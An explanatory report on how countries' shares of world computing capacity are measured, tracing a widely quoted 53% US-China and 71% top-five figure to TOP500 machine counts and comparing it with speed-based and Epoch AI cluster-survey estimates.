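# The share of the world's computing capacity held by the United States, China and the top five countries

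## What a country's share of computing capacity means

Computing capacity, or compute, is the amount of calculation that machines can do in a given time. Governments used to track it mainly for science and defence. Since researchers began training AI systems on graphics chips, around 2010 to 2012, compute has become one of the main inputs to AI, and which countries hold it has become a political question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute is easier to count than data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects and a large AI project needs thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power. Outsiders could in principle count these chips, but nobody has a full register of the world's machines, so every published share is an estimate from a partial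 list.

According to a widely quoted estimate, the United States and China together hold about 53% of the world's computing capacity, and the top five countries hold about 71%. The estimate is usually quoted without a date or an explanation of what kind of computing capacity it measures. It could refer to supercomputers in public laboratories, the chips that run chatbots, or something else.

This matters because the possible measures disagree. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the United States and China's combined share at 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because they may be shares of different things.

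The 53% and 71% figures have no label, but if the United States and China are the two largest holders, the source must cover at least ten countries. The next three countries share 18 percentage points, so the fifth holds at most 6%. No country below it holds more, so the remaining 29 points must be split among at least five others. The wording is another clue to the source, because Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2025) uses the same phrase for speeds from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

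### FLOP/s and precision

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these it performs each second, written FLOP/s. The amount of computation in a job, such as training a model, is a total in FLOP. The similar abbreviations cause a lot of confusion. Multiplying speed by time gives the total, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, sometimes called a petaflop/s-day. National capacity, as used in the 53% claim, is a speed.

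Even the counting of single operations has a wrinkle. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one step. Manufacturers count that step as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects statistics on AI.)

Precision, the number of bits a machine uses for each number, makes a much bigger difference. A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number has about three. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors build up over many repeated steps. Neural networks tolerate lower precision, so most AI work runs at 16 bits or fewer. Lower-precision arithmetic also takes less circuitry, so designers can fit far more arithmetic units on a chip.

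The top speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it works with. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates that speed from the chip's design. The H100 has 528 units built for multiplying matrices. In a 16-bit format, each unit does 512 multiply-and-add steps, or 1,024 FLOP, per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. This gives a total of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 32 bits, on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, the figure is 67 trillion, about a fifteenth as much, and the chip is no faster than that at 64 bits. A country's total FLOP/s therefore also depends on the precision chosen, and a country with many AI chips and few scientific machines will look far bigger at 16 bits than at 64.

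According to the same page, Nvidia doubles the quoted speed for cases in which two out of every four values are zero, although the chip does no more arithmetic. Using the doubled figure for one country's chips and the plain figure for another's would overstate the first country's relative capacity by a factor of two. All of these numbers are also theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data. A benchmark such as Linpack, the test behind the TOP500, gives a measured speed. Linpack results also come with a peak figure, but the owners who submit a machine decide how to calculate it.

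### The H100-equivalent

The H100-equivalent expresses any AI chip's speed as a multiple of one H100:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{speed of the chip}}{\text{speed of an H100}}$$

A chip's speed and the H100's have to be compared at the same precision, and the choice of precision can change the result. For example, 10,000 chips that each reach 500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits count as about 5,000 H100-equivalents. If the chip runs no faster at 8 bits, whereas the H100 roughly doubles its speed, the same 10,000 chips count as about 2,500 at 8 bits. The measured capacity of a country that relied on such chips would then be half as large.

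*Transformative AI and Compute* breaks computing hardware down into logic, memory and interconnect (the links between chips), and an H100-equivalent measures only logic. A thousand H100-equivalents scattered over twenty buildings therefore count the same as a thousand in one tightly linked cluster, though the cluster is much better suited to training a single large model. This omission is probably tolerable in a rough national total, but it is a serious gap when assessing who can train a frontier model.

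### Which machines, and in what unit

A country's share of computing capacity depends on which machines are counted. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) uses the TOP500 list as "a proxy for national compute capacity", which is reasonable for a study of scientific research. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, points out that the AI indexes of Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights also draw on the TOP500. The list is less suitable for that purpose, because it ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic and includes only those whose owners submit a result.

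Surveys of AI clusters, such as Epoch AI's, count large groups of linked AI chips. Other surveys cover every AI chip sold, or whole data centres. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) defines a data centre as the hardware together with the power, cooling and security around it, and one data centre may hold several clusters. Much of the computing in data centres is for banking, web browsing and video, so a country's share of data centres reflects its capacity for general internet services as much as for AI.

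A country's share could also depend on the unit used to measure capacity. Epoch AI's table of clusters has columns for operations per second, H100-equivalents, number of chips, power capacity in megawatts and hardware cost, any of which could be used to calculate a national share.

Counting machines is the crudest option, since a small machine counts as much as a giant one. *AI Compute*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a similar method for cloud computing, which counts cloud regions, the physical hubs from which large providers rent out hardware. This is a workable way to find out whether a country has any such hub, but a poor measure of how much hardware the hub contains. Counting chips is somewhat better, but it treats old and new chips as equal.

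Megawatts are a practical measure because companies rarely publish the speed of their hardware, as Pilz and Heim note, and power capacity is easier to find. They calculate that a 20-megawatt data centre could host roughly 16,000 H100 chips, since a standard server with eight H100s has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts. They call this a simplified estimate, and it assumes that all the power goes to H100 servers. In reality, cooling takes 10 to 30% of the electricity, newer chips do more calculation per watt than older ones, and many data centres hold few AI chips or none. Two countries with equal megawatts can therefore differ widely in FLOP/s.

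Investment value is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because a dollar buys different amounts of hardware in different places and years, but it can still be better than a simple count. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, weights its comparison of American and Chinese operators by investment value because the number of operators gives a skewed picture of their capacity.

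### Dates, stocks and flows

The stock of capacity is everything installed at a given date. The flow is what countries add over a period, such as a year's chip purchases. Each year's stock is the previous year's stock plus the flow, minus whatever owners retire.

When capacity grows fast, a country's share of existing capacity (the stock) can differ greatly from its share of newly added capacity (the flow). Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity and one country holds 40 of them. Over the next year the world adds another 100, and that country takes 80. Its share of the flow is 80%, while its share of the stock rises from 40% to 60%, if nobody scraps anything. All three percentages are correct and could appear in the same year as "the country's share of computing capacity", so a figure without a date is of little use in a period of rapid building.

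Import records measure the flow of chips into a country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that combines customs and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. To estimate a country's stock from such flows, an analyst has to add up several years and guess how many chips have broken down or moved elsewhere. Some publications use a third kind of total. Bianchini and colleagues rank countries by cumulative supercomputing capacity from 1995 to 2024, which includes machines scrapped long ago. That total suits a history of investment but is a poor measure of current capacity.

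### Hosted, owned and used shares

Suppose a cluster is in Norway, an American company owns its chips, and a French laboratory rents all of them. The capacity counts as Norwegian by location, American by ownership and French by use.

In colocation, one company runs the building, power and cooling, and other companies install their own hardware there. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 40% of data centres worked this way. The hardware's owner may use it or rent it out over the internet as cloud computing, to customers almost anywhere.

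The hosted share is the easiest to estimate because data centres stay in one place. The OECD has measured it for public cloud AI compute by mapping physical locations. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also assign machines to the country where they are located, but caution that many can be used remotely, so location does not show who uses them. The owned share assigns capacity to the owning company's country, usually that of its headquarters. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* uses a similar measure based on who operates each data centre, though the operator may not own the chips.

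The share of computing capacity each country uses is the hardest to measure, because cloud companies seldom publish who their customers are. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by Dror Poleg, estimates it indirectly by adding up the estimated training compute of notable AI models for each year and dividing it among the countries associated with those models. This gives a share of the FLOP used over a year, whereas the other measures give a share of FLOP/s on a particular date. It also leaves out the computing used to run finished models for customers.

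Whether to count computing capacity by host, owner or user depends on the question. The host government can tax a data centre, regulate it or cut its power. The owner's government may be able to order the company to drop a foreign customer. The user gets the model trained there. A claim that a country "holds" some percentage of the world's capacity leaves unclear which measure is meant. For countries that host a lot of foreign-owned hardware, most of the figure can depend on whether capacity is counted by host or by owner.

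### From these choices to a percentage

Once someone has fixed the list of machines, the unit, the date and the rule for assigning machines to countries, the share itself is simple:

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_i a_{ic}\,x_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the size of machine $i$ in the chosen unit, and $a_{ic}$ is the fraction of that machine counted toward country $c$. For a hosted share, the fraction is 1 if the machine is in the country and 0 otherwise. For owned and used shares, it can be between 0 and 1, for example when companies from two countries split a cluster. The fractions for each machine add up to 1, so the shares of all countries add up to 100%.

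Rank the countries from the largest share, $S_{(1)}$, downwards. The two-country and five-country shares are then

$$T_2 = S_{(1)} + S_{(2)}, \qquad T_5 = S_{(1)} + S_{(2)} + S_{(3)} + S_{(4)} + S_{(5)}$$

The 53% claim is about the combined share of the United States and China. That share equals $T_2$, the sum for the two largest countries, only if the United States and China rank first and second on the list in question.

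An invented world with three countries shows how much the choices matter. Arvia has ten machines of 2 exaFLOP/s each (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, here at 16-bit precision). Belmar has six machines and Corda has four, all of 8 exaFLOP/s each. The total is 20 machines and 100 exaFLOP/s. Companies from Corda own two of the machines in Belmar, and each of the other machines belongs to a company from the country where it is located.

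| Country | Share of machines hosted | Share of FLOP/s hosted | Share of FLOP/s owned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arvia | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Belmar | 30% | 48% | 32% |
| Corda | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Arvia leads by number of machines, Belmar by hosted speed and Corda by owned speed. If Corda's companies rented 30 exaFLOP/s to laboratories in Arvia, Arvia would lead by speed used, with a 50% share.

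The two-country share is 80% in every column of the table, but the two countries are Arvia and Belmar in the first column and Belmar and Corda in the others. A match between two summed shares is therefore weak evidence that they come from the same measure. Anyone tracing the 53% and 71% to a source should check the individual countries as well as the totals.

All of this assumes a complete list of machines. If one is missing, its country's capacity and the world total are both understated, so that country's share comes out too low and every other country's too high. If Belmar had a secret machine of 25 exaFLOP/s, its true hosted share would be 73 out of 125, or 58%, instead of 48%, and Corda's would be 26% instead of 32%.

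## The TOP500 list and the source of the 53% and 71% figures

The phrase "computational capacity" and the arithmetic both suggest that the 53% and 71% figures come from the TOP500. On the November 2023 list, the United States and China together had 53% of the machines, and the top five countries had 71%. If the figures do come from there, they are shares of the number of machines, not of computing capacity. Adding up the machines' speeds gives different shares for the same list. Later editions also give different shares, mainly because Chinese owners stopped submitting results.

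### How the list works

The TOP500 started in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. Its founders repeated it that November out of curiosity, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The owner or manufacturer of a machine runs a test called Linpack and submits the result through a web page, and the editors rank the 500 fastest machines.

Linpack makes the machine solve a very large set of linear equations, with $n$ equations and $n$ unknowns, where every unknown can appear in every equation. The program eliminates the unknowns one after another until it can solve for the last one, then works back through the rest. For large $n$ this takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations, so a run that lasts $t$ seconds gives a speed of

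$$R \approx \frac{2n^3}{3t}$$

The best speed the machine reaches, with an answer accurate to the 64-bit standard, is its Rmax.

The data file for the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem size $n$ as about 37.6 million for the top machine, LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen. Solving a problem of that size takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At LineShine's Rmax of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, the run must have taken about four and a half hours, and the table of coefficients alone would fill some 11 petabytes of memory. A large Linpack run ties up the whole machine, which affects who chooses to do one.

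The TOP500 editors assign each machine to the country where it is located, so a country's share of the list reflects the machines it hosts, whoever made them. China's share would be much larger if machines were assigned by the manufacturer's country. DIGITIMES reported that Lenovo, a Chinese company, made 161 of the machines on the November 2024 list. Only 63 machines on that list were in China, so at least 98 of Lenovo's must have been abroad.

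### A count of machines gives both figures

In November 2023 the United States had 161 machines on the list and China had 104, as insideHPC's *A New Day for the TOP500* (2023) and the press release on TechPowerUp (2023) both report. Together that is

$$\frac{161 + 104}{500} = 53.0\%$$

DKRZ (2023), the German climate computing centre, put Germany's total at 36. With 32 machines for Japan and 23 for France, the five-country share is

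$$\frac{161 + 104 + 36 + 32 + 23}{500} = \frac{356}{500} = 71.2\%$$

The Japanese and French counts are less well documented than the other three, but the five-country share would round to 71% with any combined Japanese and French total from 52 to 56. The five countries are very likely the right ones, since IREG Observatory, which follows academic rankings, named the same five for the previous edition. France's 23 machines are 4.6% of the list, which also fits the 6% maximum that the 53% and 71% figures imply for the fifth country.

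The explanation is convincing because both figures match the same edition of the list, 53% for the United States and China and 71% for the top five countries. A match on 53% alone would prove little, because the combined American and Chinese share of systems on the list fell from 69% in 2019 to 36% in 2026 and had to pass near 53% at some point.

This account of where the figures came from is still a reconstruction. No known publication derives the two figures, and the claim doesn't include shares for individual countries that could be used to check it. Five large companies are also reported to hold 71% of AI computing power, an unrelated figure that could easily be confused with the share held by the top five countries.

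A reader who knew Our World in Data's label for the TOP500 speeds could have mistaken a table of machines by country for a table of capacity, which may be how a count of machines turned into a share of capacity. Others deliberately use the count as a measure of national strength. Lowy Institute's *Supercomputers* (2026), from an Australian think tank, includes it in an index of national power, although with a weight of only 0.44%. The newspaper China Daily used the count more loosely. Its *Top 10 countries with the most supercomputers* (2022) described the machines as ones that countries "own", and called China's 162 and the United States' 126 "nearly two-thirds" of the total, when they made up 57.6%.

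### The same list by speed

If the 53% and 71% figures are shares of computing capacity, they should match the shares calculated from the speeds on the November 2023 list. The five-country figure, at least, does not seem to match.

The United States had a larger share of the TOP500 list by speed than by number of machines. TOP500's *November 2023* (2023) has six American machines in the top ten, led by Frontier at 1,194 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s). Those six had a combined speed of 2,705 petaFLOP/s, about 39% of the total of about 7,000 petaFLOP/s for all 500 machines. They made up 1.2% of the list by number, and all 161 American machines together made up 32%.

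China had no machine in the top ten. Finland, which is far outside the top five countries by number of machines, had the world's fifth-fastest, LUMI. At 380 petaFLOP/s, LUMI provided more than 5% of the total speed, while France's 23 machines made up a smaller share of the total number of machines.

Bianchini and colleagues added up the speeds by country, and their supplement puts the top four countries at 74% of "global computational capacity" in 2023. If that figure describes the November list or something close to it, the top five held at least 74% by speed, which rules out 71%. By count, the top four had 333 machines, or 66.6%, which is a good reason to prefer the count as the source of the 71% figure.

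The same supplement also reports that the top 5% of countries held 58% of capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. Bianchini and colleagues have 56 countries in their data, and 5% of 56 is 2.8, so this group is about three countries (or two, if they rounded down), not five.

For two other editions, it is possible to set the American and Chinese shares by count and by speed side by side.

| Edition | Measure | United States | China | Together |
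| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Machines | 23.6% | 45.4% | 69.0% |
| November 2019 | Rmax | 37.8% | 31.9% | 69.7% |
| June 2025 | Machines | 35.0% | 9.4% | 44.4% |
| June 2025 | Rmax | 48.4% | about 3% at most | about 48 to 51% |

In CDRinfo's 2019 figures, the two measures give the same total but divide it differently. China led by number of machines and the United States by combined speed, because the average American machine was about 2.3 times as fast as the average Chinese one.

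In June 2025, according to the World Bank, high-income countries hosted 86% of the listed machines but 97% of their capacity. The Bank classes China as a middle-income country, so China's share was at most 3%. China's 47 machines were mostly old and, by the standards of the list, slow.

### Why China's count fell

The combined count has kept falling since it passed 53%.

| Edition | United States | China | Combined share of machines |
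| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 118 | 227 | 69.0% |
| November 2022 | 126 | 162 | 57.6% |
| June 2023 | 150 | 134 | 56.8% |
| November 2023 | 161 | 104 | 53.0% |
| November 2024 | 173 | 63 | 47.2% |
| June 2025 | 175 | 47 | 44.4% |
| June 2026 | 162 | 30 | 38.4% |
| November 2026 | 163 | 18 | 36.2% |

The June 2026 counts are from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and the November 2026 counts are from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). For November 2024, Quartz gives the United States 173 machines and Voronoi gives it 172, which changes the combined share by 0.2 percentage points.

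By June 2026 Japan, with 44 machines, and Germany, with 41, had overtaken China, so the combined share of the United States and China was no longer the two-country share defined earlier. By November China was seventh.

Almost all of the movement in the table comes from China, where owners had stopped submitting their new machines. Computing capacity therefore appears to be spreading out, with other countries' share of the 500 machines rising from 155 in 2019 to 319 in November 2026. The American count also rose over those years. InsideHPC noted in November 2023 that China no longer sent in results for its most powerful systems. DKRZ said that China had "again" reported no figures, although several exascale machines (at least 1 exaFLOP/s) might be running there. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*, this was still the case in June 2025.

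When a country stops submitting machines, its count falls as faster machines from elsewhere push its older ones off the list. The minimum speed needed to stay on the list keeps rising, and went from 2.662 petaFLOP/s in June 2026 to 2.857 in November. The 27 new machines on the November list displaced 27 others. China's count fell by 12, so at least 12 of the displaced machines were Chinese.

A Chinese ranking of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers is independent evidence that China kept building them. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* counted 21 machines in the ranking's top 50 that dated from 2021 to 2023. The ranking had no exascale machines either, so it may well be incomplete too.

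China's earlier totals were probably somewhat inflated. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) says that Lenovo used to submit Linpack results for clusters of the kind used to host websites. These clusters can run the benchmark but would not normally be called supercomputers. Some of the 227 Chinese entries in 2019 may have been such clusters, in which case that peak overstated China's position and the later lists understate it.

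Leaving a few fast machines off the list barely changes a country's machine count but can greatly change its share of total speed. If China had been running two unlisted machines of 1 exaFLOP/s each in November 2023, including them would have raised its count from 104 to 106. The world total would have risen from about 7 to 9 exaFLOP/s, and those two machines alone would have given China 22% of it. The share held by the six American machines in the top ten would have fallen from 39% to 30%.

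### What LineShine changed

LineShine, which had never been on the list, entered it in first place in June 2026. Its Rmax was 2.198 exaFLOP/s, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine that had led until then. TOP500 (2026) describes LineShine as the first machine in China to lead the list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. It kept first place in November 2026, when the top ten did not change.

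The total for all 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine accounts for nearly three-fifths of the increase. It made up 11.7% of the June total. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives a total of 19.57 exaFLOP/s for November, which makes LineShine 11.2% of that list. China's other 17 machines must each have reached at least 2.857 petaFLOP/s to make the list, so China's share was at least 11.5%. Since TOP500 reports no other big Chinese system, the share is probably around 12%.

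Within about a year and a half, China's share of the list's total speed rose from at most 3% to about 12%, while its share of the machines fell from 9.4% to 3.6%. The first change happened because one owner submitted one machine, and the second because many old machines dropped off the bottom of the list. We can't infer much from either change about how much computing hardware China added in that time.

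The top ten sets a minimum for several countries' shares in November 2026.

| Country | Machines in the top ten | Combined Rmax (petaFLOP/s) | Share of the whole list's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 | 4,735 | 24.2% |
| China | 1 | 2,198 | 11.2% |
| Italy | 2 | 1,049 | 5.4% |
| Germany | 1 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Japan | 1 | 442 | 2.3% |
| Switzerland | 1 | 435 | 2.2% |

These ten machines, 2% of the list, have just over half of its total speed. The American figure is far too low an estimate because it leaves out 159 machines. Voronoi put the American total at 6.5 exaFLOP/s in November 2024. If it has only stayed at that level, the United States had about a third of the speed on the November 2026 list, and the United States and China together had about 45%. Their combined share by number of machines was 36.2%, so the 53% is out of date by either measure.

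LineShine's lead also depends on the measure. El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, at 2,821 petaFLOP/s to LineShine's 2,736, but LineShine reached 80% of its peak on Linpack, while El Capitan reached 64%. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a test that depends more on how fast a machine can move data in and out of memory, as many scientific simulations do. Its HPCG speed was 22 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its Linpack speed.

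Lower precision changes the order much more. A test called HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as Linpack, to the same final accuracy, but does much of the arithmetic with fewer bits. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s on it, and LineShine came fourth with 7.9. Tom's Hardware explains that LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), not graphics chips, and that it and the AMD-based machines are meant for different work. LineShine accounts for 34% of the combined speed of LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora on Linpack, but 17% on HPL-MxP. China's share would therefore shrink if the list measured these machines with a test closer to AI work.

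### Why the list misses most AI capacity

Even when the owner of an AI cluster submits a result to the TOP500, the rank from the 64-bit test greatly understates what the machine can do. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine that runs on Nvidia's B200 AI chips, ranked 21st in June 2026 with an Rmax of 135 petaFLOP/s. LineShine was 16 times as fast on that test, but only 2.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision test, where CHIE-4 reached 3.3 exaFLOP/s.

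Most companies with large clusters don't submit a benchmark result to the TOP500. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine with Nvidia H100 chips, took third place in November 2023, the highest rank a cloud system had ever reached, and in 2026 it was still the only hyperscaler's machine in the top ten. Companies have little reason to take part, because the benchmark would take a large cluster away from paying customers or a training run for hours, and the result would show competitors how big the cluster is. The list therefore misses a large amount of computing capacity. In May 2025 El Capitan was the fastest machine on the list, yet Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimated that it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI.

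The newest hardware increasingly goes to places the list doesn't cover. The 27 new entries in November 2026 were the fewest in the list's history, and the list's total speed rose by only 4.4% in six months. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centres, which are taking the hardware.

These omissions lower both countries' shares of the TOP500, because the missing machines are mostly American and Chinese. In the first half of 2025, the United States had 48% of the TOP500's speed and China at most about 3%, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put them at about 75% and 15% of the performance of AI supercomputers. Germany, Japan and Italy, which submit their large public machines, have larger shares of the TOP500 than of AI supercomputer performance.

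## Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters

The estimates of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey that researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published in April 2025. The researchers searched public sources for clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar AI chips, whereas the TOP500 depends on owners' submissions. Commercial analysts keep similar databases, but they sell access and rarely explain their methods.

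### How the researchers counted

The researchers ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. They also searched country by country for each year. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the names and chip counts of clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 candidates that people checked by hand. The researchers added machines from the TOP500 list that have AI chips, clusters mentioned in reports on well-known AI models, and listings from chip rental marketplaces.

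Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The team keeps the analysts' method private because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports later lost the relevant text or carried malware. The public dataset leaves out the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). Rounding can change a cluster's size by up to a third, and outsiders can't easily check the Chinese entries without names.

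To qualify, a cluster had to use AI chips and stand on a single campus. When it started up, it also needed at least 1% of the performance of the fastest cluster known at the time. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Until August 2024, fewer than 1,000 had been enough. Epoch AI later fixed the minimum at 1,000 for clusters built after 2024. The rule excludes clusters too small to train large models, but it also misses much of the capacity of any country that spreads its chips over many small sites.

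The search produced 501 clusters for 2019 to 2025, 225 older ones, and 99 entries that failed the definition. Before calculating national shares, the researchers removed those 99, along with 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that might not be single clusters, 15 doubtful ones and 113 planned ones:

$$825 - 99 - 92 - 36 - 15 - 113 = 470$$

For each remaining cluster, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the manufacturer's peak speed at 16 bits, leaving out the doubling that some chips can achieve by skipping zero values. Where a TOP500 entry gave only the number of processor cores, Epoch AI divided it by the cores per chip to get the number of chips. It chose 16 bits because 92% of the clusters support it, although AI developers moved from 32-bit towards 8-bit arithmetic over the period. When an owner had expanded a cluster, Epoch AI replaced the older entry with the newer one. It then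 added up the speeds by host country.

### The shares in spring 2025

In March 2025 the totals were as follows.

| Host | 16-bit speed (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 910 | 850,000 |
| China | 190 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 56 | 50,000 |

The United States had about 75% of the world total and China about 15%, measured by 16-bit speed. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gave the same shares for May. The two countries' combined 90% is far above the 53% in the widely quoted claim.

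The United States had 4.8 times China's capacity by 16-bit speed, but 7.7 times by H100-equivalents. To calculate H100-equivalents, the researchers took each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed. This lowers the count for chips that run no faster at 8 bits than at 16. China's clusters would be worth about 192,000 H100-equivalents if compared at 16 bits. The researchers' method reduces that total by 43%, but reduces the American total by only about 8%.

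Companies owned less than 40% of the surveyed capacity in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or large government subsidies. The performance of the leading company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. This helps explain why Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were strong in public supercomputing, now have small shares. Most companies that build the largest clusters are American.

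### China's 40% in 2022

China's share of the dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. The researchers say they are unsure whether the rise was real or resulted from sparse data.

The data were thin. At the end of 2021 the Chinese clusters had a combined speed of 18.8 exaFLOP/s, of which one machine, Sunway OceanLight, provided almost 6. The team hesitated to include OceanLight because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Without it, China's share would have been about 31%.

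*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adds up the dataset month by month and gives somewhat higher totals than the original survey. It shows China's share falling as abruptly as it had risen, from 36% in March 2022 to 25% in May, although China's capacity rose slightly. The American total more than doubled in those two months, from 29 to 66 exaFLOP/s. A few machines could account for that increase, since Frontier, the fastest cluster in the dataset that June, has 14 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits.

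A single cluster can still change a country's share noticeably, even though the world total in the same data had passed 2,000 exaFLOP/s by July 2025. Adding one unlisted Chinese cluster the size of Colossus (198 exaFLOP/s) would raise China's share from 18% to 25%.

### How unequal coverage biases the shares

The researchers estimate that the dataset holds only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared the dataset with estimates of chip production and of large companies' chip stocks. They also looked for the clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half. Coverage varies widely between companies, and the dataset includes, for example, 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of the AI chips Google makes for itself, and none of Apple's. Government machines are also easier to find than company ones.

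Low coverage does not bias national shares if it is equally low everywhere. The researchers believe coverage is roughly equal for the United States and China, and they consider the country shares robust. They compared their total for China with an estimate by IDC, a market research firm, and found that their survey covered 10 to 20% of the country's 16-bit capacity in each year from 2020 to 2024.

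The dataset's coverage of China appears much lower when measured by chip counts. It includes about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, 3% of the recent Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owns, and none of Tencent's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the IDC comparison, because many Chinese entries list a speed without naming the chip. But the researchers found no comparable FLOP/s total for the United States, so they used chip counts to estimate American coverage. The evidence that the dataset covers the two countries equally is therefore fairly weak.

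The effect of unequal coverage is easy to calculate. If $s_c$ is a country's share of the dataset and $v_c$ is the fraction of its capacity that the dataset includes, its true share is

$$S_c = \frac{s_c / v_c}{\sum_j s_j / v_j}$$

Suppose the dataset includes 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing the observed shares by these fractions gives 75/0.20 = 375 for the United States, 15/0.10 = 150 for China and 10/0.15 = 67 for the rest, or 592 in total. China's true share is then 150/592, or 25%, instead of the observed 15%. The table also shows the result if the American and Chinese coverage rates are swapped.

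| Coverage (US / China / rest) | United States | China | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% / 15% / 15% | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| 20% / 10% / 15% | 63% | 25% | 89% |
| 10% / 20% / 15% | 84% | 8% | 93% |

China's share varies threefold across these cases, all of which assume coverage within the researchers' 10 to 20% range. The combined share of the United States and China hardly changes, because when one country's share falls, the other's rises by nearly as much. If the dataset covers 15% of the capacity in these two countries, it would have to cover only about 2% of the capacity elsewhere for their combined share to be as low as 53%. That is unlikely, since governments own many of the large machines in the rest of the world.

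### A ranking that counted planned sites

In 2025 TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, used the same dataset to produce a very different ranking. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* put the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and China seventh, with 400,000. The National reported the ranking that August in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025), which quoted TRG's statement that the UAE "has" 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity.

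Almost all of the UAE's total comes from sites that had not been built. Epoch AI's dataset includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with 20 million H100-equivalents, listed as "Planned" for 2030, and the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project, with 2.5 million, listed as "Planned" for 2029. Together they account for 97% of the UAE's H100-equivalents in the ranking and 6 of its 6.4 gigawatts. The same problem affects the other countries that ranked above China.

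| Country | TRG's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Large sites marked "Planned" (millions) | Planned dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 | 2025 to 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 | 2029 and 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 2028 to 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2027 |

The match is an inference, because TRG published only national totals with the ranking, but six close matches are hard to explain otherwise. About half of the American total is a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI labels "Unlikely". None of the large planned sites listed is Chinese. The ranking therefore compared China's existing clusters with what other countries hoped to have by 2031.

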